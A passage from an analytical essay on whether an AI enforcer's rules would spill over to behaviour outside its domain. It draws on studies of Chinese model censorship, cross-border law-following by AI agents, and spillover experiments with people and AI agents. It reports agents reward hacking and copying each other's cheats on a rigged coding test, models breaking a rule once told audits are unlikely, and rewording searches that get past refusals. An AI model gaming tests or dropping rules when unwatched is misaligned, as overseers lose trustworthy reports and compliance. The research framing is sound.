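| Filter | Runs separate software that blocks questions or answers about polls on Italian connections | People who appear to be in Italy |
| Run-time instructions | Adds hidden text to each Italian conversation, telling the model not to report polls | People who appear to be in Italy, if the model obeys |
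| Trained weights | Trains the model not to report Italian polls | Everyone, including anyone who downloads the model |

Varying a rule by place gets harder towards the bottom of the table. Access policies and filters can use the location of the connection, as geoblocking does. Instructions can include that location, and the model usually follows them. The weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce every answer, are the same for every user, and the model can infer a user's location only from clues in the text it receives.

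A company could train the model to withhold polls only when told in its instructions that the user is in Italy. But if the company published the weights, whoever ran a copy would write those instructions.

### Filters around Chinese models

Chinese models provide the best evidence on whether rules for one place affect a model's behaviour elsewhere, because Chinese law requires political restrictions and people use the models worldwide. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or separatism. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so a refusal to a user in Canada is outside their domain.

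Much of the enforcement happens in filters. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) put 80 sensitive queries to five hosted chatbots, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi. They used English and both Chinese scripts, ran each test five times, and intercepted the traffic between the chatbot and the user's computer. Some filters blocked the question, and others blocked the answer or the web search behind it. In some cases the model's nearly complete answer had reached the user's computer before separate software replaced it with an error message.

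A filter run by a service applies only to requests sent through that service. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on questions about companies' annual reports. Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions as "high risk" through Moonshot's own service, but answered all 20 when the same requests went through another company's service.

The refusals also show how crudely a filter can work. Eight concerned a Chinese state-owned drinks company whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping. Two concerned Ralph Lauren, the American clothing company, whose report mentions that protests in Hong Kong had disrupted business. Six concerned Nintendo, for no apparent reason. Only 18 refusals remained in the final data from 23,736 attempts with eight Chinese models. Moonshot could presumably relax its filter for English questions about foreign companies, but losing a few answers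 about annual reports gives it little reason to.

### Refusals inside the weights

Other restrictions come from training. DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that R1's censorship carries over to smaller models trained on its answers, which a filter on DeepSeek's servers could not explain. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's written reasoning with its final answers on 99 heavily censored topics. For nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more of the relevant keywords than the answer did, so the model left out information it had.

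DeepSeek seems to have added much of R1's censorship late in training. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored only 13.4% of them. Any other model would censor fewer of these prompts, since they were chosen because R1 censored them, but the gap is so wide that this selection probably doesn't explain all of it.

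*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones, using 145 questions about Chinese politics, each asked 100 times. When asked in Chinese, the Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the American models at most 2.8%. The Chinese model with the lowest refusal rate was released before the 2023 rules took effect, which suggests that the rules mattered, though it is only one model.

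A more revealing experiment changed only the place each request was about. For *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote 216 requests about lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. A third were set in China, a third in a foreign democracy and a third in invented towns. The table gives the percentage that each group of models refused in English.

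| Models | Set in China | Set abroad | Set in invented towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it pointed the user towards official channels. A model can therefore apply different rules to requests *about* different places. But an exile in Toronto who wants to help organise a petition in Shanghai gets the same refusal as someone living in Shanghai.

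The 24% figure roughly measures how far the restriction extends to foreign politics. It is a little over a quarter of the rate for China, while the American models refused none of the same requests. Part of the 24% may reflect general caution, since the Chinese models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone, a kind of speech that Chinese censors have often tolerated on social media. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify such requests instead of helping with them, three of the four correctly classified 95% of them as harmless in this sense. Developers who risk punishment for allowing too much may train their models to refuse more than the state requires, or safety training on other subjects may have spread to politics.

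The experiment cannot show whether a model's weights or a filter blocked an answer, because both kinds of block counted as refusals. It also cannot show that Chinese law caused the pattern, since American models were more cautious about China too.

### Language as a stand-in for location

The weights cannot detect a user's country, but they respond to the user's language. In November 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, and found that its answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, with still less agreement in Spanish and Arabic. According to *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), another Chinese model, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 politically sensitive questions accurately in English but in Chinese refused those about Tiananmen, censorship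 and Hong Kong.

This confines the restriction to some extent, since most foreigners don't write to a chatbot in Chinese. But language is a poor guide to where a user is. A Mandarin speaker in Singapore gets the restricted answers, while someone in Shanghai who writes in English may avoid them.

Counting refusals can also be misleading when comparing languages. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign countries shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20. But 23% of the models' answers in Chinese avoided helping without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English.

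### What other developers can remove

A restriction in published weights applies in every product built on them unless the builder removes it. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that changed R1's political behaviour without training a new model. One method finds the parameters most closely tied to censorship and removes them, reportedly with little loss of ability elsewhere. Rewording a request can also get around a restriction. An automated search for new wordings got the Chinese models in Liu and colleagues' study to comply with 74.5% of the English requests they had initially refused.

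Reports differ on whether ordinary product development removes the official slant from Chinese models. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model whose answer was that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. The answer from a model derived from it was that China had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". But MPF's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built on Chinese models had trouble removing the slant. The result probably depends largely on how hard a developer tries to remove it. A company making a tool for sorting invoices has no reason to test the tool's answers about Xinjiang, so the restriction stays in the product unnoticed.

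Some influence enters earlier still, through the text that models learn from. Fortune (2026) reports on a *Nature* study that found several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media, at rates from 3% to nearly 10%. Chinese officials had no authority over the American companies that trained these models, but the companies had collected text from a web that Chinese media policy had helped to fill. A company cannot easily remove that influence for users in one country.

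Anyone designing an AI enforcer therefore faces a trade-off in where to put each rule. A filter can apply a rule in only one place, but whoever runs the filter can quickly broaden it. Training a rule into the model's weights makes it harder for an operator to change, but every copy of the model will then have it. Designers could train in the limits they want to hold everywhere, such as a ban on acting outside the domain, and put local rules in the instructions.

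### Products limited by region

Companies already limit AI products by region when they choose to. In January 2026, after people had used Grok, the chatbot built into X, to make sexualised pictures of real people, X announced two restrictions. It said it had stopped all users from using Grok to edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating such images, but only in places where they are illegal. Both restrictions applied to the same product, so technology did not determine which one would apply worldwide.

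A regional block works only as well as the safeguard that enforces it. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit AI-made images were still on the platform. Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026) reported that Virginia and Oregon sued in November, alleging that the companies had misled consumers about their safeguards. The courts have not yet ruled.

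Other companies have kept products out of the EU or delayed them there. Apple released its AI features on American iPhones in October 2024 but, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms, held them back from iPhones in the EU until the end of March 2025. Such a delay leaves people outside the EU almost unaffected by its rules, since Americans got the product unchanged while Europeans had to wait.

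Withholding downloadable weights is harder, because a company cannot geoblock a file that people have already copied. When Meta released Llama 3.2 in 2024, it instead used the licence to deny people living in the EU and companies based there any rights in the models that could process images. Europeans could still use products that others had built with those models.

### Influence without a rule

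A model can also change what people do when nobody is enforcing any rules. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects connected with their own culture, with or without suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western writing styles and also changed what they wrote about. They saved the American participants more effort than the Indian participants.

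This isn't spillover in the strict sense, because the Indian writers could ignore any suggestion without penalty. The experiment also doesn't show whether they kept writing that way afterwards. But it does mean that confining a model's prohibitions to one domain would not confine all of its influence. If an AI enforcer also drafted letters or gave advice, people outside its domain could pick up its habits of expression without encountering its rules.

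### Which country's law an agent should follow

X's regional block depends on where the user is. If someone in a country that allows such images makes one of a woman in Britain, the block doesn't protect her. AI agents that act across borders raise the same problem more often, because the user, the server and the person affected may all be in different countries.

O'Keefe and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. They contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would harm their user's interests too much. A law-following agent in effect enforces the law by refusing to carry out illegal acts. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) gives several reasons to prefer law to moral principles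 as a guide: democracies enact it, it is more precise, and there are accepted ways to settle what it means. These advantages are clearest within one country, since a law passed in Texas, for example, has no democratic authority over people in Germany.

Consider a buyer in Texas who tells an agent to phone a supplier in Germany, negotiate a price and secretly record the call. The agent was developed by a Californian company and runs on a server in Canada. Criminal law in Texas and Canada generally allows a recording if one party to the call consents, while California and Germany generally require everyone's consent. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists the main candidates for the governing law, and they lead to different results in this case.

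| Law the agent follows | Does it record secretly? | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The user's (Texas) | Yes | The supplier loses the protection of German law |
| The server's (Canada) | Yes | The answer could change if the company moved the job to a German data centre |
| The developer's (California) | No | California's rule governs a call with nobody in California |
| The affected person's (Germany) | No | The agent has to find out where she is, and German law restricts a Texan at home |
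| All four | No | The strictest rule always wins |

The server's law is the weakest candidate because it has little to do with the people involved, and a company could choose it by moving its machines to the country with the laxest rules. Using the developer's law would apply California's rules worldwide. The choice between the other two depends on whom the rule is meant to protect. The user's law limits each country's rules to users in that country, but lets people use agents to do things to foreigners that the foreigners' own law forbids. The affected person's law prevents that, but extends every country's law to anyone who deals with its residents.

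Obeying all the laws at once seems safe, and in this example it costs only a polite question at the start of the call. But the restrictions add up. If a typical task has a 10% chance of being illegal in any one country, and the chances are independent, an agent that obeys *n* countries' laws refuses a share of

*1 − 0.9ⁿ*

That is 10% of tasks with one country, 34% with four and 65% with ten. Real laws overlap, so the share would rise more slowly. The approach also fails when one country requires what another forbids.

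O'Keefe and colleagues would not require agents to obey every law, and suggest concentrating on fundamental ones such as the core of criminal law. This would remove many conflicts, since murder is a crime everywhere, but some would remain because secret recording is also a criminal matter in Germany. They also consider having an agent predict what a court would decide, as American federal courts do when they must predict how a state's highest court would interpret that state's law. But a federal judge already knows which state's law applies, while the agent in the example would first have to decide which country's court to predict.

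They also worry that in an autocracy, an agent that rigorously followed the law could become a tool of repression. If agents had to follow the law of the place their actions affected, the problem would spread across borders. A Canadian's agent would have to refuse to help with a protest in any country that had banned it, much as Chinese models now refuse to help with petitions in Shanghai. An exception for unjust laws would avoid this, but someone would have to decide which laws were unjust, and the agent would again rely on contested moral judgments.

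Today's models often guess which country's rules apply. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven American and Chinese models on 60 short prompts about matters such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed American law for 74.5% of the English prompts and Chinese law for 53.3% of the Chinese ones. All seven showed the same tendency. A Canadian or a Nigerian writing in English could easily get American rules without being told they were American.

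Wang and Suresh recommend that a model ask where the user is, or state which country its answer covers. For agents, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues suggest using location data, contracts that specify the governing law, and legal databases that the agent can consult as it works. These methods all operate at run time. An agent can be trained to respect whichever law applies, but its training can't include where its next supplier will be.

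Some ways of enforcing law-following would extend a country's law abroad. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that government AI agents might refuse to deal with agents that were not verifiably law-following. A foreign company that wanted to sell to the American government would have a reason to use an agent certified under American standards, and might use the same agent for all its customers. They also raise the possibility of AI chips that run only certified agents, perhaps as a requirement for the government's own systems. If manufacturers sold the same chips everywhere, the hardware would enforce the rule, and a buyer in Brazil could not remove it by retraining the model.

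## Whether people and AI agents keep to a rule where nobody enforces it

People can keep to a rule outside the area it covers, out of habit or because they expect others to keep to it, even when they know nobody will check. We can learn little about this from firms, since a firm that applies one policy worldwide is mostly responding to costs. Economists have tested it in the laboratory, where they can tell people exactly where a rule stops applying.

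### Two identical games, one of them enforced

In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021) had groups of four play two games side by side for 20 rounds. In each game, every player received 20 points and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and split it equally, so each point given returned half a point to every member of the group, including the giver. If *gᵢ* is player *i*'s contribution, that player earned

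*20 − gᵢ + 0.5(g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)*

Each player finished with 40 points if all four gave everything, and with 20 if nobody gave anything. But if one player gave nothing while the other three gave everything, that player finished with 50 and the others finished with 30 each. A purely selfish player therefore gives nothing, whatever the others do.

Some groups played both games without a rule. For the others, one game had a minimum contribution, and anyone who gave less lost all their income from that game for the round. With the minimum set at 20, a player who gave everything earned at least 10 points and a player who gave less earned nothing, so even selfish players had reason to comply. Players broke the rule in seven of 1,760 decisions, according to the working-paper version by Engl, Riedl and Weber (2017).

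The second game had no minimum, and players could see on their screens which game had the rule. The table gives average contributions over the 20 rounds, calculated from the working paper's results. The last column compares the rise in the unenforced game with the rise in the enforced one.

| Rule in the enforced game | Enforced game | Unenforced game | Spillover as a share of the direct effect |
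|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 9.2 | |
| Minimum of 20, imposed | 20.0 | 12.5 | 30% |
| Minimum set by the lowest of four votes | 17.0 | 12.3 | 38% |
| Minimum of 0 or 20, set by majority vote | 19.1 | 9.9 | 7% |
| Rising minimum, imposed | 17.4 | 11.1 | 23% |

The first two rules produced clear spillover, but it grew over time only under the voted minimum. Engl and colleagues added the last two rules to find out why. Groups that voted started with an average minimum of 7 and ended close to 18. When the experimenters imposed the same rising minimum on new groups, the spillover grew there too, so the gradual increase seems to matter more than the vote.

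The majority vote produced a minimum of 20 in 93% of rounds, so the rule was similar to the one in two other versions of the experiment, but the spillover was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate of 30 to 40% therefore describes only those two versions. Engl and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Where spillover occurred, it did not keep cooperation high. Under the imposed minimum of 20, giving in the unenforced game peaked at 14.5 points in the third round and fell to 6.9 by the last, compared with 4.3 in groups without a rule. People who gave were more generous under the rule, but the share of decisions to give something was almost the same, at about 78% in the unenforced game against 76% without a rule. An enforcer that relied on this effect would improve the conduct of people who were already fairly cooperative, and they are not the people most likely to build a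 weapon.

After the 20 rounds, everyone played once more without any rule, first with the same group and then with strangers. Players who had experienced either of the first two rules gave more to their old group than players who had not. With strangers, the increase was statistically significant only after the voted rule. An AI enforcer would usually impose its rules without a vote, so the imposed rule is the closer comparison, and the evidence that it has a lasting effect on how people treat strangers is weaker. However, players under the imposed rule expected more from strangers and were more willing to match what others gave.

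### Why people gave more

Before running the experiment, Engl and colleagues gave reasons why a rule in one game might raise or lower giving in the other. The table compares these reasons with the results.

| Possible mechanism | Predicted effect on unenforced giving | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People want to show that they are law-abiding | Higher | Habitual rule-followers did not respond more strongly |
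| The rule expresses a norm that people want to follow | Higher, especially after a vote | Voted rules had no larger effect than imposed ones |
| The rule is a focal point that leads people to expect more from others | Higher | Expectations rose before anyone had seen what others gave |
| People resent being controlled | Lower, especially under an imposed rule | Giving rose overall |
| People care only about the total, and others are already giving more | Lower | Giving rose overall |
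| The need for a rule suggests that others are selfish | Lower, especially after a vote | Giving rose overall |

To identify habitual rule-followers, the experimenters asked players to put each of 30 balls into one of two baskets. The yellow basket paid twice as much, but the instructions told them to use the blue one. Players who obeyed this pointless rule more often were no more affected by the minimum contribution.

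The evidence better supports an explanation based on expectations. In the first round, players under the imposed minimum of 20 predicted that the others would give 12.4 points in the unenforced game, compared with 11.3 among players without a rule. Many people in such games give more when they think others will. The difference is small and only marginally significant, but at that stage it could not have come from watching others cooperate.

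The rise in giving shows only that the three mechanisms that would lower giving were weaker than whatever raised it. Engl and colleagues treat the rise as ruling those mechanisms out, but some players may have resented the rule and given less while a larger number gave more.

The same people played both the enforced and the unenforced game. This resembles an AI with authority over a short list of acts, because the people under it also do many things that aren't on the list. It is a poor model of an AI with authority over one country, because people in other countries would never have lived under the rule. The experiment also could not test for displacement, because each game had its own 20 points. Players could not respond to the minimum by moving points into the other game, as someone who pays tax on wages might ask to be paid in cash.

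### Habits that carry over, and some that reverse

Other experiments find that people take habits of cooperation into new situations. In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Peysakhovich and Rand used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to cheat. When the same pair plays repeatedly, cooperating can be in a player's own interest, because cheating loses the other player's future goodwill. Some subjects played under conditions that supported cooperation and others under conditions that did not. All then played one-off games, where generosity could bring no later reward. According to Health Canal's *Good Habits Can Instill 'Habits of Virtue'* (2015), rules that encouraged cooperation led people to respond altruistically even in new settings.

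*From Good Institutions to Generous Citizens* (Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand, 2017) came closer to testing an enforcer, because it had a central authority punish people who contributed too little. People who had played under effective punishment were later more generous, but no more willing to pay to punish selfishness. If this holds more widely, an enforcer could make people behave better outside its domain without making them more willing to punish others there.

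Trust does not seem to carry over in the same way. The published version of Engl and colleagues' experiment added games in which one player decides whether to trust another with money. The American Economic Association's *Beyond institutional enforcement* (2021) reports that greater cooperation did not lead to more trust.

Enforcement can also make people behave worse elsewhere. In *Fraud Deterrence Institutions Reduce Intrinsic Honesty* (2021), Galeotti, Maggian and Villeval compared public transport passengers who had just met ticket inspectors with passengers who had not, and gave both groups a chance to keep money that wasn't theirs. Those who had met inspectors were more dishonest, even if they had bought a ticket.

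Belot and Schröder (2016) report a similar reaction in *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*. They hired students to identify euro coins and checked some of the students' work for mistakes. The students whose work was checked were less punctual than the others, although the checks had nothing to do with arriving on time.

The difference might be partly due to what people learn about one another from enforcement. In the public-goods game, players who had to contribute a minimum saw everyone in their group contribute. A ticket inspection may remind passengers that many people travel without paying, and Galeotti and colleagues thought that learning about the prevailing norm was the most likely cause of their result. An AI that prevented crimes quietly would give people little new information about one another, but if it publicised every attempt it stopped, people might conclude that wrongdoing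 was common.

### Facebook users after a deletion

In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022) analysed 412 million Facebook comments by American adults between June and August 2022. Software scored each comment on how likely it was to break the rules on violence and incitement. Facebook usually hid comments that scored above one threshold. Above a higher threshold, it usually deleted the comment and warned the commenter. Comments just above and just below the deletion threshold are almost the same, so a difference in what the commenters did next is probably an effect of the deletion.

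First-time offenders whose comments fell just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted in the next week. Deletion reduced that by 0.12, or about half, and the reduction was still visible after 28 days. Users whose comments were deleted also wrote about five fewer comments in the first week, compared with an average of 13 for users just below the threshold, but this effect faded. They seem to have resumed commenting while breaking the rules less often.

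Hiding a comment had no significant effect on its author's later conduct. One possible reason is that deletion came with a warning, while the author of a hidden comment may not notice it was hidden. An enforcer that acts invisibly may therefore block bad conduct without teaching anyone to avoid it. But the software used a lower score threshold for hiding comments than for deleting them, so the two groups were not equally bad.

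Deletion also affected people whom Facebook had not punished. In threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting a comment led to about 0.9 fewer hidden or deleted comments by other participants. These people saw no sign that a comment had disappeared, so fear of punishment cannot explain the change. More likely, the deleted comment was no longer there for them to react to. The effect did not appear in longer threads, where any one comment matters less.

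All of this happened on Facebook, where the software was still monitoring comments. The study measured later rule-breaking by counting the comments that Facebook hid or deleted, so a user who had learned to word threats in ways the software missed would seem to have stopped making them. Banned Reddit communities often became more hostile after moving to sites with little moderation, which is a reason to doubt that people keep to rules once enforcement ends. The Facebook results are good evidence that automated enforcement changes how people behave inside its domain for at least a month, but they don't show that the change continues outside it.

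### Reading under surveillance

Surveillance can also discourage people from doing things that no rule forbids. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and one cause is uncertainty about where a rule's boundary lies. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, that revealed how widely the agency monitored the internet. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use*, examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views had been rising, but they fell abruptly that month and then continued to decline.

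Reading an encyclopedia article about terrorism is legal in the United States. If fear caused the decline, the agency changed conduct that it had no authority to punish and may not have wanted to change. This would be a kind of spillover, because readers stayed further from the forbidden conduct than the law required.

The evidence that fear caused the decline is indirect, because page views do not show who stopped reading or why. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and some people may have read about the same subjects elsewhere or with software that hid their identity. It is hard to separate the effect of surveillance from anything else that changed that summer, because there is only one date at which surveillance became widely known. The suddenness of the decline at that date counts in favour of Penney's explanation, but it is not enough to say how much of the decline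 was due to surveillance.

If an AI watched the whole world for signs of biological weapons, even a modest chilling effect would matter, because a great many people read about viruses and few have any reason to build a weapon. The effect would depend on what people believed the AI could see and report. Snowden's documents, for example, changed what people knew about the NSA's surveillance without increasing it.

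### Simulated agents that learned to punish

AI agents may account for much of the behaviour outside a future enforcer's domain, and they can acquire habits in other ways. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster and colleagues (2022) trained simulated agents to gather berries. One kind was poisonous, but the harm came so long after eating that agents struggled to connect the two. The community had a rule against eating it. Any agent that broke the rule was visibly marked, and the others earned a reward for punishing a marked agent.

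In some communities, a second kind of berry was also forbidden although it was harmless. Agents there learned sooner to punish violations and to avoid the poisonous berry, because the extra rule gave them more violations to practise on and what they learned from one rule carried over to the other.

Both rules had enforcers, so the experiment doesn't show that agents would obey where nobody could punish them. It is more informative about the enforcer, and suggests that a designer could make an AI reliable on the few important rules by training it on many minor ones. The same training might also give the AI a general tendency to punish, which would make it harder to confine the AI to enforcing a short list of rules.

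### Language models and rules without a penalty

Current language models often follow a rule even when no penalty is mentioned. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The models' instructions mentioned a state regulation requiring certified suppliers for large purchases. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions stated the requirement plainly and mentioned no penalty, ten of the models chose a certified supplier every time, and the other two did so in 96% and 83% of trials.

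The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Seven of the 12 models complied less often than before. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% to 34%, and Gemma 4 31B from 100% to 48%. The other five models did not change in this comparison, although Okamoto and colleagues describe the drop as affecting every model. They compare the drop to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as the price of being late.

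The experiment tested only keeping quiet about penalties, which is different from announcing that there are none. Still, the results suggest that information about weak enforcement can lead some models to weigh up whether to follow a rule they would otherwise treat as an obligation. An AI enforcer that published its exact boundary and penalties would reassure outsiders who were obeying only because they were unsure whether they could be penalised. It might also lead some AI agents that would have followed the rule outside the domain without considering penalties to stop following it there. That would make it easier to confine the enforcer's influence to its domain, but people who benefited from the agents' good behaviour would be worse off.

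Punishment by other players also seems to affect language models differently from people. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a public-goods game in which players could pay to punish one another after each round. This raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens among people, but among agents contributions fell by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. Some agents punished the most conspicuous contributor in the first round, before anyone had provoked them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) let agents choose each round between a group with punishment and one without, and its subtitle reports that reasoning models "become free-riders" in these games. If enforcement does not improve conduct where it applies, no improvement can spread to situations without enforcement. But neither game had a central enforcer that took away a violator's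 whole income.

### Cheating that spread between agents

Agents that work together can also learn from one another's violations. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to write a program and could run some tests on it, but one of them required a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent could submit correct code and fail, report the problem, or cheat.

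In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' programs, each labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work, although both groups had the same written rule. A single sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted was enough to start the cheating. Of 68 lone agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

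Catching a cheat often did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer of the submissions approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record copied it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An accepted cheat may signal permission, which fits the effect of the labels. Any cheat, accepted or not, also gives other agents a working method, which would explain why they copied cheats marked as rejected. An enforcer that publishes details of the violations it catches could also spread those methods. Nobody has yet tested whether removing a rejected cheat from the record would stop the copying.

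Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by warning others early. After one of them posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% still copied one marked as accepted in the record. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. After three rounds, cheating was at 12% when honest agents posted warnings and 30% when they stayed silent.

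The results differed greatly between models. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When Vaid showed an accepted cheat to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Cheating therefore does not always spread, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and another study found the opposite ranking between Anthropic and OpenAI models.

Whether an agent cheated again on a new problem depended on what it could remember. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem. An operator can clear an agent's memory, which nobody could do to Engl and colleagues' players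 before they met strangers, so habits that agents pick up while working may be easier to contain than human ones.

An AI might enforce a rule on agents in one country that share a code library with agents abroad. The foreign agents' violations would stay in the library and appear to be accepted, so the agents under enforcement could copy them. That would weaken the rule even where it is enforced, and give the AI a reason to ask for control of the library.

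### What a powerful enforcer would change

In Engl and colleagues' enforced game, detection was certain and the penalty automatic, which makes the experiment one of the few studies of people under something like perfect enforcement. People still gave more in the unenforced game in most versions of the experiment, even though the boundary between the two games was perfectly clear. An enforcer could therefore have some effect outside its domain even if everyone knew exactly where its rules applied.

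But the rule in that game was easy to like, since everyone earned more when everyone obeyed. An AI might enforce rules that some people thought unjust or that benefited only one side. Players also had little to fear, because the worst penalty was losing a round's income from one game, and the rule ended when the experimenters said so. A superhuman system that could disarm a country might cause far more resentment, or so much fear that people avoided anything they thought it might punish. An experiment with students playing for small sums cannot show which reaction would be stronger.

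Habits also need practice. In Engl and colleagues' study, players made the required contribution 20 times in a row, alongside an almost identical choice. People pay taxes and obey speed limits often enough to form habits, so an AI that enforced everyday rules could change how they behaved in similar situations elsewhere. But hardly anyone ever decides whether to build a biological weapon, so a ban on building one would give most people no habit to carry over.

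AI agents could acquire a lasting habit without such repetition of their own. The agents in Vaid's experiments had fixed weights, so they lost whatever they had learned when the conversation ended. Developers could make such learning permanent by training later models on records of agents' work. Models trained on records from an enforcer's domain might learn to follow its rules everywhere. If the records included cheats that a test had wrongly accepted, the models might learn to cheat everywhere, though Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats in training data would have that effect.

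## Whether other authorities can stop an enforcer at the border

People outside an enforcer's domain may not have to change anything if their own courts or government can keep the enforcer out. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 is a good test because it covers foreign services that people in Britain use. The government estimated that the Act would cover about 100,000 providers worldwide, 25,000 of them British (Smith, 2026, *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*). The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but it needs help to collect from a company that keeps all its money abroad.

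### 4chan's case against Ofcom

4chan is an American forum where people post anonymously. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records that in April 2025 Ofcom asked 4chan for its written assessment of the risk that users would encounter illegal content. 4chan did not answer, and Ofcom opened an investigation that June. In August the companies behind 4chan and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, D.C. Neither company has a physical presence in Britain.

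According to the law firm Katten, the forums argued that Ofcom's demands had no legal effect in the United States because Ofcom had emailed them instead of using the two countries' legal assistance treaty. The forums also relied on their constitutional rights, including free speech, and on Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from liability for what users post.

Ofcom kept imposing penalties while the case went on.

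| Date | Reason | Fixed penalty | Daily penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Not answering two requests for information | £20,000 | £100 |
| March 2026 | No effective age checks for pornography | £450,000 | £500 |
| March 2026 | No adequate assessment of illegal content | £50,000 | £200 |
| March 2026 | Information missing from the terms of service | £20,000 | £100 |

Each daily penalty could run for about 60 days, which would bring the total to £594,000.

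Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the forums' lawsuit on September 15, 2026. American law normally protects foreign governments and their agencies from civil suits, except over commercial activity. The forums claimed that this exception applied. Curcio (2026) explains in *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* that Contreras rejected the claim because Ofcom was regulating, not doing what a private business does. He wrote that the forums wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

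Contreras did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violated the right to free speech, or whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States. But he did comment on what might happen if it tried, and Byrne (2026) quotes his remarks at length in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. Contreras thought Ofcom would probably have to go to an American court to collect, and noted that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution. He cited a 1995 case in which a court refused to enforce a British judgment on free speech grounds. He added that American courts do not necessarily have to enforce foreign judgments that are penal, meaning that they punish rather than compensate.

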